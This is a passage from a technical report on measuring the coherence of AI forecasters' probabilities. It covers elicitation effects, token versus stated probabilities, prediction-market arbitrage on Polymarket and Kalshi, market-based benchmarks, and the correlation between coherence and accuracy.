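The slope M is the Martingale Score. Suppose M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05. A model that starts at 80% will end at 83% on average, and one that starts at 20% will end at 17%. Its reasoning tends to push it further in the direction it already leaned. He et al. call this belief entrenchment and found it across many models and prompts. Forecasting was among the subjects most prone to it.

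The score misses some violations. A model that always raised its forecast by five points would have a slope of zero, even though its updates would be predictable. Random errors in reading the first forecast tend to make the slope negative, so they can't explain the positive scores. A systematic error could explain them if the second model read cautious opening sentences as less certain than they were.

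A model can also get a positive score by updating coherently from a poor first forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of many events, of which only 10% happen. As evidence comes in, its forecasts will fall on average, even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The martingale property applies to the changes the forecaster itself expects, and the world may not match its expectations. A model that starts with a timid estimate and improves it by thinking could also get a positive score. The results show that the models' changes of mind were predictable, which is a fault, but not necessarily one in their reasoning.

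### Does explicit Bayesian updating help?

A forecasting system could avoid incoherent updates by using a program to apply Bayes' rule. The language model would estimate how likely each piece of news was if the event was going to happen and if it wasn't.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found this explicit Bayesian method less accurate than a looser one on resolved ForecastBench questions. In the looser method, the model searches for news in up to ten steps. At each step it writes down a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and no formula controls how the probability changes.

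Keeping the written record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score on questions from prediction platforms from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, but GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall gain. Murphy doesn't know why, though he notes that the record made the two Gemini models' forecasts vary much less between runs.

An explicit update can be worse because the result of Bayes' rule depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Suppose an article is four times as likely to appear if the government is going to be defeated as if it isn't. Reading it raises the forecast of a defeat from 20% to 50%. A second article then repeats the first one's claims. If the program treats the second article as independent evidence with the same ratio of 4, the forecast rises to 80%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The correct ratio for the second article is close to 1, because someone who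 had read the first would expect other outlets to repeat it whether or not the government was going to lose.

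## How does the way of asking change measured coherence?

A model's coherence score depends on how the tester elicits its probabilities, including the wording of the prompt, the number of questions in it, and the method of turning the reply into a number. When Andrews and Sarkar changed only the elicitation for GPT-OSS-120B, its average Dutch-book profit ranged from almost zero to about ten times its usual level.

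### Separate sessions and joint prompts

Suppose a tester wants forecasts for four ranges that cover every possible stock return. If the tester asks about each range in a separate session, the model can't see its other answers, so the four forecasts will add up to 100% only if it reaches compatible views of the stock each time. If one prompt asks about all four ranges, the model can answer 16%, 34% and 33%, then subtract to get 17% for the last. This shows that it can keep visible numbers consistent, but not that it would answer 17% if asked only about that range.

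Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, express the difference as a formula. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places. If y1, y2 and y3 are three answers from separate sessions, the probability of getting all three is:

P(y1) × P(y2) × P(y3)

In a joint prompt, each answer can depend on the ones before it:

P(y1) × P(y2 | y1) × P(y3 | y1, y2)

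The same difference affects sums of forecasts. Suppose each of the four stock forecasts has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 4 points. In a joint prompt, the model can offset a high forecast with a low one, so the total can be exactly 100% even though each forecast's error still has a standard deviation of 2 points.

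Joint answers can also be more coherent but less accurate. Lei and Cooper found that these answers formed more consistent curves but matched the given points less closely and more often broke the rules of the stated type of curve. They attribute this to early errors that carry forward into later answers. The same could happen with forecasts. If a model first gives 30% to a range that should get 15%, the other three ranges must share 70% instead of 85%. But the experiments used numerical curves and no written reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of events.

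### Changing the prompt for one model

Andrews and Sarkar ran their elicitation experiments on the next-day stock questions described earlier, with 14 events for each stock. The table compares each variation with their standard method, in which they asked each question in a separate session.

| Variation | Average Dutch-book profit |
|---|---|
| Add the share of the past 60 returns in each range | Lower |
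| Prescribe a forecasting procedure | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |

The first two results are surprising together. The frequencies add no information to the 60 returns the model already has, but they save it from counting. The prescribed procedure is to count the returns in each range, use the proportions as starting estimates, and then apply judgment. The first two steps alone would give perfectly coherent forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar don't explain why the procedure made coherence worse, but the last step may encourage the model to adjust each forecast differently.

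A headline could have a similar effect. After reading about a profit warning, a model might raise its forecast for a large fall in the stock from 15% to 20%. Asked in another session how likely the stock is not to fall that much, it might give the headline less weight and stay at 85%. The two forecasts would add up to 105%. The headline might still make the forecasts more accurate on average, so lower coherence is not by itself a reason to withhold news from a forecaster.

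Putting two questions in each prompt helped only when the questions were opposites. The other pairs were either events that overlap without one containing the other, such as "from −1 to 1" and "above 0", or events that can't happen together. In those pairs, the model can't calculate one answer from the other.

Asking about each pair of opposites together can't remove all the incoherence. Three probabilities determine a coherent forecast for four ranges, since the fourth must bring the total to 100%, so the 14 forecasts must satisfy 11 independent equations. The model can satisfy seven of them within a session, one for each pair, but the other four link answers from different sessions. With all 14 questions in one prompt, the model can satisfy every equation, and the remaining profit was about as small as rounding would produce.

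Asking related questions together doesn't make every system more coherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text. They sent it ten related questions about the same passage, first separately and then in one request. In both cases, the probabilities Jev gave to a statement and its negation added up to a total that was off from 100% by 6.4 percentage points on average. Grouping the questions changed Jev's answers no more than repeating the same request did. Grouping improves coherence only if the system uses the other questions when it answers each one.

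### Irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted a short note from the user between the stock's history and the question. There were seven versions, in which the user:

- had drunk coffee that morning;
- had a phone battery at 70%;
- had about 10% of their savings in the company;
- was scared about what the stock might do;
- loved gambling and taking big risks;
- felt very optimistic about "this";
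- knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, including the ones about coffee and the phone battery. Only the gambling note is missing from the list of significant results. The optimistic note and the gut-feeling note had the largest effects, so at least one of them produced the tenfold increase that Andrews and Sarkar report.

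A small bias in every answer can produce a tenfold increase. Suppose a coherent model would give the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, but the gut feeling moves each answer 5% of the way towards 70%. The forecasts become 18.7%, 35.8%, 35.8% and 18.7%, which add up to 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range makes 0.0225 per ticket, compared with the model's usual average of 0.0021.

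The gut-feeling note is also a less clean test than the others. It accompanies a different question in each session, so the user ends up claiming a 70% chance for each of four mutually exclusive ranges. A model that gives the user's opinions a little weight will become incoherent because those opinions are incoherent. The optimistic note has a similar problem if the model takes "this" to mean the event in the question. A model should ideally give almost no weight to someone who admits to knowing little about forecasting. But the notes about coffee and phone batteries have no bearing on a stock's return, so the increases they caused are clearer evidence of a fault.

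### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several answers to each question can't raise the Dutch-book profit above the average profit of the separate runs. This is because the profit is the distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, and the average of several coherent sets is also coherent.

The benefit of averaging repeated runs depends on how much of a model's incoherence is noise. The improvement was modest for GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs and most of its contradictions recurred. For GPT-5.1, averaging ten runs removed about three-quarters of the negation error on the ForecastBench questions described earlier.

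Li and colleagues estimate this noise directly by asking Jev every question twice. If a model is coherent apart from noise, its forecasts for a statement and its negation will miss 100% by some random amount. The difference between the totals in two runs contains two such errors, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of one error. This gives an estimate of the gap that noise alone would produce:

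noise floor = average of |total in run 1 − total in run 2| / √2

Jev's noise floor was 1.3 points, about a fifth of its actual gap of 6.4. This floor is based on the system under test, unlike the frequentist metric's allowance for noise. The two requests were identical, so the floor doesn't cover noise from rewording, which Potash found to be substantial in chat models.

### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

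Testers commonly get a probability from a language model in one of two ways. They can ask the model to state one, or they can ask for a one-word answer and read the probability that the model's reply begins with "yes". The second method works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one.

Li and colleagues compared both methods on an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Jev as a third system. They work at Northeastern University in Shenyang and do not mention a tie to TypeSafe, but their paper has no competing-interest statement. They used 160 passages, each of which fits exactly one of three labels, such as supporting a claim, contradicting it or leaving it open. For each passage, they asked whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. These questions are about text, not future events, but the two probabilities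 in each pair must still add up to 100%.

| System and method | Average gap from 100% | Average total | Pairs off by more than 10 points | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 105.4% | 19.0% | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, stated | 12.2 points | 105.4% | 11.9% | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen, first token | 29.3 points | 73.6% | 66.5% | 196 | 4 |

The same model's stated probabilities were too high in total, while its token probabilities were far too low. With the token method, it leaned towards "no" on both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. For the label "entailment", which means that a claim definitely follows from the passage, it gave an 11% probability that the label was correct and a 42% probability that it was not.

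The table also shows that the choice of summary statistic can change a ranking. Jev had a smaller average gap than Qwen's stated probabilities but more often missed by over 10 points, because Qwen's errors were rarer but larger.

Li and colleagues cite research that gives several reasons to distrust token probabilities. The most likely first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write. The probability of one answer can be split among several ways of phrasing it, and a model can favour a particular label whatever the question. Splitting doesn't explain the Qwen results, because the recognised versions of "yes" and "no" typically accounted for about 97% of the probability, and excluding the cases where they accounted for less than 80% made almost no difference.

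A token probability may also not represent a degree of belief. Suppose a model believes that three labels have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, and answers each yes-or-no question with its best guess. It will answer "no" all three times, so its token probabilities of "yes" could add up to nearly zero even though its beliefs are coherent. This could partly explain why Qwen's added up to 71% on average. It can't explain the 196 pairs, because a model that thinks a label is unlikely should answer "yes" when asked whether the label does not apply.

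Probabilities from a multiple-choice question add up to 100% by construction, but they can still differ from the probabilities a model gives when asked about each option separately. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. For a given label, they differed from its answers to "Which label applies?" by 9.1 points on average. Rescaling the separate probabilities to add up to 100% left a difference of 9.6 points, so the total was not the only problem.

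Li and colleagues tested one language model with its reasoning mode switched off, and they note that other models may do better. They cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up almost perfectly to 100%.

### Direct answers and written reasoning

Written reasoning could help a model use relevant facts and calculate correctly. It could also reduce coherence if the reasoning includes different considerations each time the model answers a related question.

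Paleka and colleagues collected data that could separate these effects. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1 in two versions each. One version had to answer with only a number, while the other had to write out detailed reasoning first. The paper's tables don't compare the two versions of any model, but the researchers have released the forecasts.

The closest comparison in the tables is between two different models on questions based on news articles. GPT-4o-mini answered directly, while o1-mini reasoned first. The table shows how often each broke a rule, as judged by the arbitrage threshold, and whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

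| Check | Would 50% pass? | GPT-4o-mini, direct | o1-mini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 43% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 27% | 53% |
| Consequence | Yes | 10% | 18% |
| And | Yes | 20% | 23% |
| Or | Yes | 13% | 48% |
| And-or | Yes | 38% | 57% |
| Expected evidence | Yes | 27% | 45% |
| But | No | 75% | 63% |
| Conditional | No | 88% | 66% |
| Double conditional | No | 85% | 54% |

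GPT-4o-mini, answering directly, had an average arbitrage score of 0.030, half of o1-mini's 0.06, so it was more coherent by that measure. But it did better on the seven checks that a constant forecaster passes and worse on the three that a constant forecaster fails, which suggests that its answers changed too little between questions. They did vary, since its Brier score of 0.185 was well below the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether reasoning caused the difference in coherence.

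Even the six matched pairs wouldn't completely isolate the effect of reasoning. In the direct version, the model had to fill in a numerical field, while in the reasoning version, GPT-4o-mini extracted the number from the model's reply. Paleka and colleagues added this step because they worried that a strict format would harm the reasoning. Unlike the direct prompt, the printed reasoning prompt also mistakenly asks for a small probability if the question is unlikely to resolve "no". Most models probably understood the intended meaning, but a single confused answer can break a coherence rule.

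### Rounding, temperature and parsing

Rounding limits how small a contradiction a test can detect. Rounding forecasts to four decimal places can create almost no Dutch-book profit, but rounding to whole percentages can create up to 0.005, more than twice GPT-OSS-120B's average score. Rounding to multiples of five percentage points can create up to 0.025. If a test used whole percentages, a score of 0.002 could come from contradictory forecasts or only from rounding.

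Rounding can also hide contradictions. Forecasts of 93% and 6% for an event and its opposite add up to 99%, but rounding them to 95% and 5% removes the gap. This may have helped Qwen, because 70% of its stated probabilities were either 5% or 95%. Rounding helps less with three alternatives. For example, a model that rounds three equal probabilities of one-third to 35% each gets a total of 105%.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model picks the most likely token. Andrews and Sarkar set the temperature to 1 where they could, but the providers of the GPT-5.6 and Claude models didn't accept the setting. Li and colleagues obtained Qwen's stated probabilities at a temperature of zero. Neither study varied the temperature to measure its effect. Lowering it should reduce contradictions caused by random variation, but it can't remove those that the model repeats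 every time. GPT-OSS-120B showed little random variation even at a temperature of 1.

The parser, the program that extracts a probability from the reply, can affect the score too. Andrews and Sarkar accepted only replies in the exact format they had requested and repeated any request that failed. Retries can bias a test if a model fails more often on difficult questions or if a length limit cuts off its longest reasoning. They could hardly have biased the experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, since only about 1.2% of requests needed a retry, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. Researchers who see many more failures should report which questions were affected.

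### What a test report should state

For two coherence scores to be comparable, their reports need to give more than the model's name, the questions and the scoring rule. They should also state:

- the full prompt, including any system message and background information;
- which questions the model could see together, and in what order;
- whether the probability was stated or read from tokens, and to how many decimal places;
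- the model version, provider, date, temperature, reasoning setting and length limit;
- how many times the tester asked each question, and whether averaging came before or after scoring;
- how the parser worked, and how many replies it rejected;
- how much the score changed when the tester repeated or reworded the questions.

A single score measures the model together with its prompt. Lei and Cooper reach the same conclusion about predicting curves, and treat the method of asking as part of the system's specification. In the stock experiments, the choice of model changed the average profit by a factor of about 100, and a one-sentence note changed it by a factor of about 10. Differences between models can therefore be real and large, but a model with a small lead under one prompt may not lead under another.

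A tester who wants to make a claim about the model itself would have to compare models under several reasonable prompts and find that the ranking holds. Someone deploying a forecaster only needs to test the prompt they intend to use. If users can add their own text, the test should also include the kinds of remarks they are likely to make.

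## What does arbitrage across related prediction markets show?

On prediction markets, people can place the same kinds of bets as in the earlier examples, but with real money. Prices on these markets contradict each other, often by a few cents. However, costs wipe out much of the apparent profit, and some of it would not exist even without them. Researchers also use market questions to test AI forecasters, but they have mostly measured accuracy and trading returns rather than coherence.

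### Reading a price as a probability

On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, a typical contract has two tickets. "Yes" pays $1 if the event happens, and "no" pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who gives the event a 50% chance expects to make 5 cents on average by buying "yes" for 45 cents. Such purchases push the price up toward that estimate, so people usually read a price of 45 cents as a 45% chance. This reading is approximate because even a ticket certain to pay $1 in a year is worth slightly less than $1 today, since the buyer could have earned interest on the money.

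Polymarket's trading system keeps the two tickets on one contract consistent. As Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, if one person offers 60 cents for "yes" and another offers 40 cents for "no", the platform takes their dollar and creates one ticket for each. Nothing so direct links the prices of different contracts, which can contradict each other in three ways:

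- The "yes" prices for all the possible outcomes of one event may not add up to $1.
- A contract on a candidate winning at least 300 electoral votes may cost more than one on the same candidate winning the election. The same can happen with an earlier and a later deadline.
- Two platforms may charge different prices for the same event.

### When a contradiction is not a profit

Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and "yes" tickets on them cost 45, 35 and 27 cents, or $1.07 in total. A trader buys "no" tickets on all three for 55, 65 and 73 cents, or $1.93 in total. Two candidates must lose, so two of the "no" tickets pay $1 each, and the trader makes 7 cents.

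But a quoted price is often the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest price a seller accepts (the ask). If those are 2 cents apart, each "no" ticket costs 1 cent more than its quoted price. The table adds an assumed fee of 1 cent per ticket and interest of 4% a year.

| Costs included | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted prices only | $1.93 | 7 cents profit |
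| Plus the gap between bid and ask | $1.96 | 4 cents profit |
| Plus fees | $1.99 | 1 cent profit |
| Plus a year's lost interest | $2.07 | 7 cents loss |

If the event resolves in a month instead of a year, the lost interest is only 0.7 cents and the trade just about pays.

There is a simple test for whether a contradiction is exploitable before fees and interest. Buying "no" is equivalent to selling "yes" at the bid, so:

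profit from buying every "no" = sum of the "yes" bids − $1

profit from buying every "yes" = $1 − sum of the "yes" asks

If the bids and asks in the example were 6 cents apart, the bids would add up to 98 cents and the asks to $1.16, so neither trade would make money. The midpoints would still add up to $1.07. Prices of 43, 33 and 24 cents would fit between the bids and asks and add up to $1, so the offers would be coherent even though the midpoints are not.

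The trader also has to complete all three purchases. If the third price moves after the first two go through, the trader has paid $1.20 for two "no" tickets that together pay only $1 if either of those candidates wins. Large trades are harder still, because the best price usually applies to only a limited number of tickets.

Finally, the contracts have to resolve as the trader expects. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship had two declared winners, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one outcome to resolve as yes. If two of three outcomes resolved as yes in a market with different rules, the three "no" tickets would pay $1 in total instead of $2.

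### How much have traders made on Polymarket?

Saguillo and colleagues studied 17,218 yes-or-no questions on Polymarket that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. About half of the questions belonged to 1,578 events with several outcomes. The researchers grouped trades that the same account made within about an hour of each other, and counted a profit when the account bought a set of shares for less than its payout or sold one for more.

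| Kind of contradiction | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question | $10.6 million |
| Outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Separately listed election markets | $0.1 million |

Their stated total is $39.6 million, slightly less than the parts add up to. The most successful account made about $2 million.

The small figure in the last row is partly due to the method. To find related markets, the researchers sorted them by topic and end date, then had a language model list the combinations of answers that could occur together. Of 46,360 pairs of election markets, the model classified 1,576 as dependent. A program cut these to 374, and a manual check left 13. Many of the errors involved weaker connections, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency, and the model also confused the popular vote with the electoral college.

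The search required the two markets to have the same end date, which excluded most nested deadlines. It also required a group of outcomes in one market to be equivalent to a group in the other, which excluded one-way implications, such as "wins the final" implying "wins the semi-final". The figure of about $95,000 therefore doesn't measure all the contradictions between separate markets.

The larger figures can include profits that didn't come from arbitrage, because prices can change a lot within an hour. Suppose a trader buys "yes" for 40 cents and, after good news 50 minutes later, buys "no" for 45 cents. Together they cost 85 cents and pay $1, but the market's prices may never have contradicted each other. The trader may have profited only because the price of "yes" happened to rise while they held it alone.

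Using a stricter method, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found $291,424 in arbitrage profit for the same year, about a hundredth of the $29 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to outcomes of one event. They counted only complete sets of tickets that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or tickets that a trader bought and exchanged through a special Polymarket tool within about ten seconds. Part of the difference is that Saguillo and colleagues let traders leave out unlikely outcomes, and a trade that does so doesn't guarantee a profit.

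Gebele and colleagues ignored trades in "yes" and "no" on the same question. They had monitored both sets of orders for a week in May 2026 and found that the two mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated mismatches in over 308 million messages, which they attribute to delays in the data feed.

The stricter figure better indicates how incoherent the prices were, though it excludes traders who took longer than the time limits allow. Gebele and colleagues estimate a total of $1.12 million over their whole dataset, which includes 259 million trades on events listed up to the end of 2025. They left out another $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes, because the pattern looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary trading.

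### A tool that makes some contradictions rarer

Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter lets traders profit from some contradictory prices before the event resolves. In the three-way race, "no" tickets on A and B together pay the same as $1 plus a "yes" ticket on C. If A or B wins, one "no" ticket pays $1, and if C wins, both do. A trader can therefore buy the two "no" tickets for $1.20, use the adapter to exchange them for $1 and a "yes" ticket on C, and sell that ticket for 27 cents. The trader makes the same 7 cents, before costs.

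The tool helps only when the "yes" prices add up to more than $1. If they add up to less, the trader has to buy all the "yes" tickets and hold them until the event resolves. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the full set of "yes" tickets was too cheap after fees, and only 36 in which it was too expensive. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no such tool, the two kinds were about equally common. The researchers caution that the two systems also differed in other ways.

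However, the cheap sets may not all be contradictions. A set that costs 98 cents and pays $1 in six months earns about 4% a year, which could be a fair return for waiting. A separate analysis fits this explanation, since 366 of its 624 episodes lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the rest, the median duration was 16 seconds for sets that were too cheap and 8 seconds for sets that were too expensive, though the 8-second median comes from only five episodes.

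Competition has also reduced the median profit per exchange through the tool, from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

### The same event on two platforms

Contradictions between platforms last longer, because no tool can exchange a contract on one for a contract on the other. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for these contradictions among 102,275 events from ten platforms, dating from 2018 to August 2025. For each contract, a program found the 20 contracts on other platforms with the most similar descriptions in the same category and period. A language model then compared the resolution rules to decide whether the two contracts were equivalent or one implied the other. According to the researchers' checks, fewer than 2% of the accepted matches were wrong.

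About 6% of the events had a related contract on another platform. Even the most heavily traded were typically priced 2–4% away from consistency after estimated costs. Before the 2024 US presidential election was called, the adjusted gap between Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices for a Trump victory averaged about 3 cents and sometimes stayed as high as 7 cents. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that this gap exceeded a break-even level of roughly 2% in every weekly observation in October and November 2024.

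Polymarket's contract depended on the media calling the race for Trump, while Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. A trader who bought "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket would lose both bets if the media called the race for Trump but he died before the inauguration. A slightly higher price on Polymarket would therefore be coherent, though the chance of such an event would have to be several per cent to explain the whole gap.

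Prices for contracts that look the same can differ because the contracts have different terms. For contracts on New York's highest temperature, Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so both prices could be right. This was the only faulty match Gebele and Matthes found when they compared the contracts' rules and outcomes, and both their software and their human reviewer had missed it.

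In the paper's simulation, a trader who always entered the most profitable match available made 1,219% in 800 days. This is weak evidence of real profits because the strategy made only 15 trades, and choosing the highest apparent return each time makes a faulty match or an out-of-date price more likely. The simulation also assumes that one trader is allowed to use every platform, although Kalshi mainly serves Americans and Polymarket has faced different legal restrictions.

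### What do market-based AI benchmarks test?

Several benchmarks use market questions to test language models. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models news and order-book prices for Polymarket contracts, collected in February 2026. The models could place a simulated bet on each contract or skip it. Only two made money, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (17.6%) and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (6.2%).

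PolyBench measures accuracy and returns, not coherence across related contracts. Its confidence data cover only the bets each model selected, so there isn't a full set of forecasts to test for each event. But the models' outputs also included strategy labels, and six of the seven models lost money on trades labelled "arbitrage", including DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost 35.4%. Buying equal numbers of contracts on every outcome for less than the guaranteed payout can't lose money, so many of these trades can't have been arbitrage in the strict sense.

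*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, which tests accuracy and calibration but not coherence. Five models answered 300 Kalshi questions, and their prompts included each question and its rules but no market price. Nel kept at most two questions from each recurring series to avoid repetition, but this also removed many of the related questions that a coherence test would need.

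Always answering 40%, the share of questions that resolved as yes, would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.433. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so a confident "no" counted as a confident "yes". The published scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, yet it gave a probability below 50% only once. Nel interprets such results as severe overconfidence, but this mix-up is a more likely cause. Comparing each answer with its probability, a simple coherence check, would have exposed the problem before any question resolved.

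*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which continuously collects forecasts of live events. Its abstract cites small calibration errors, consistent confidence and promising market returns as evidence that many models forecast well. None of these results would show whether the forecasts for related contracts are coherent with one another.

Prediction markets offer suitable questions for a coherence test. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses Polymarket contracts that divide an economic figure, such as the inflation rate, into ranges that don't overlap. It scores models by their return on simulated bets of $1 an hour, but a researcher could also ask a model for the probability of each range and check whether the probabilities add up to 100%.

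### Comparing a model with the market

None of these studies compares a model's incoherence with the market's on the same contracts. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could trade at their models' forecasts of stock returns, so there was no market to compare them with.

Markets and models can be roughly compared using results from different questions, because comparing prices for the same event on two platforms is like a paraphrase check. At prices near 50 cents, even the widest sustained gap between Polymarket and Kalshi before the 2024 election would pass. Prices of 50 and 57 cents would score 0.005 on the arbitrage metric, half the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use for a violation. By contrast, o1-mini failed more than half of its paraphrase checks. This suggests that heavily traded markets are more coherent than the models of 2024 were, but only a test on the same contracts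 could establish it.

A test comparing a model's coherence with a market's would have to account for how markets become coherent. The trading system keeps the "yes" and "no" prices on a single Polymarket contract consistent, so a model doing worse than the market on the negation check would mean little. Separately listed contracts with different thresholds or deadlines would be more informative, because only traders' own efforts keep their prices consistent. The test should also treat the model and the market alike. A market has a bid and an ask for each contract, and its prices are coherent if any coherent set of probabilities fits between them, but a model usually gives a single number. The researcher could use the market's midpoints, though these may be incoherent even when the bids and asks are coherent, or ask the model for a buying and a selling price.

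The model must also not see the prices, or it may simply copy them. If three contracts cost 45, 35 and 20 cents, a model that repeats each price in a separate session gets a perfect coherence score without reasoning about the event. Partial copying has a similar effect. Suppose each forecast is a weighted average of the market price, with weight w, and the model's own estimate. Then:

total of forecasts = w × total of market prices + (1 − w) × total of the model's own estimates

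If the market prices add up to 100% and the model's own estimates add up to 120%, averaging them with a weight of 0.8 on the market gives a total of 104%. The model then looks five times as coherent, though its own estimates haven't changed.

A model that copies market prices can also copy their inconsistencies. A sample prompt in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another trading benchmark, lists prices of 5 cents for "yes" and 93 cents for "no" on a US recession in 2025. A model that copied both as probabilities would give the two outcomes a total of 98%, when they should add up to 100%.

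Leaving market prices out of the prompt may not prevent copying, since a model with web search can look them up. A researcher could measure copying by showing the model altered prices. If the three altered prices add up to 120% and the model's forecasts do too, its coherence when shown real prices probably came from the market.

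## Do coherence scores predict later accuracy?

A coherence score is available as soon as a model has answered. If it also predicted how accurate the answers are, we could judge forecasts about 2050 now. Coherence might predict which models are more accurate, which would help someone choose between them. It might also predict which of a single model's answers are more accurate, which would help someone decide which of its forecasts to trust.

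Coherence scores could help identify the more accurate model without helping identify a model's bad forecasts, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one model contradicts itself by 2 points on average and another by 10, and the more coherent model is also more accurate. The scores then help in choosing a model. But if the more coherent model's occasional large contradictions are equally common among its good and bad forecasts, they don't help find the bad ones.

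The studies so far support both ideas, though less firmly than their headline correlations suggest.

### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues used questions that had resolved after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. For each forecaster, they calculated a Brier score and an average violation of each check, then correlated the two across forecasters. Lower is better on both scores, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass the check.

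| Check | Would 50% pass? | Platform, arbitrage | Platform, frequentist | News, arbitrage | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | Yes | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| And | Yes | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Or | Yes | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| And-or | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
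| Expected evidence | Yes | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| But | No | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | No | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | No | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All checks combined | No | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Every correlation between coherence and accuracy is positive on questions from forecasting platforms, but five of the 20 for single checks are negative on questions based on news articles. On the news questions, forecasters that were more coherent on negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The conditional check did best, with a correlation of 0.92 on platform questions, and Paleka and colleagues suggest it as a proxy for overall accuracy.

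### How precise are these correlations?

The plots show 14 forecasters for platform questions and 12 for news questions, which is very few for estimating a correlation. The standard way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to a new scale, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of forecasters n, and convert back:

z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

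For the combined arbitrage score on news questions, the correlation is 0.49 with n = 12. Fisher's z is about 0.54, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.19, so the true correlation could be between −0.12 and 0.83.

The formula assumes that the forecasters are independent, but most are variants of one another. On platform questions, GPT-4o appears three times (two versions answering directly, and one of those also answering with written reasoning) and four other models appear twice. Counting each model once leaves eight on either set of questions, so the last column of the next table uses eight instead of 14 or 12. This is pessimistic, because the variants add some information.

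| Score and questions | Correlation | 95% interval, all forecasters | 95% interval, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, arbitrage, platform | 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| Conditional, arbitrage, news | 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Negation, arbitrage, platform | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.86 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| Negation, arbitrage, news | −0.36 | −0.77 to 0.27 | −0.85 to 0.46 |
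| Combined, arbitrage, platform | 0.62 | 0.13 to 0.87 | −0.15 to 0.92 |
| Combined, arbitrage, news | 0.49 | −0.12 to 0.83 | −0.33 to 0.89 |
| Combined, frequentist, platform | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.95 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
| Combined, frequentist, news | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.89 | −0.08 to 0.93 |

Chance can't explain all of the 40 correlations produced by ten checks, two metrics and two sets of questions. With 14 forecasters, a correlation beyond 0.53 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20, yet 12 of the 20 platform correlations are beyond that. With 12 forecasters the cut-off is 0.58, and seven of the 20 news correlations are beyond it. The largest of 40 correlations would look impressive even if coherence were unrelated to accuracy, but the conditional check did well on both sets of questions, so its 0.92 is unlikely to be a fluke. It may still be an overestimate, as the largest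 of many correlations usually is.

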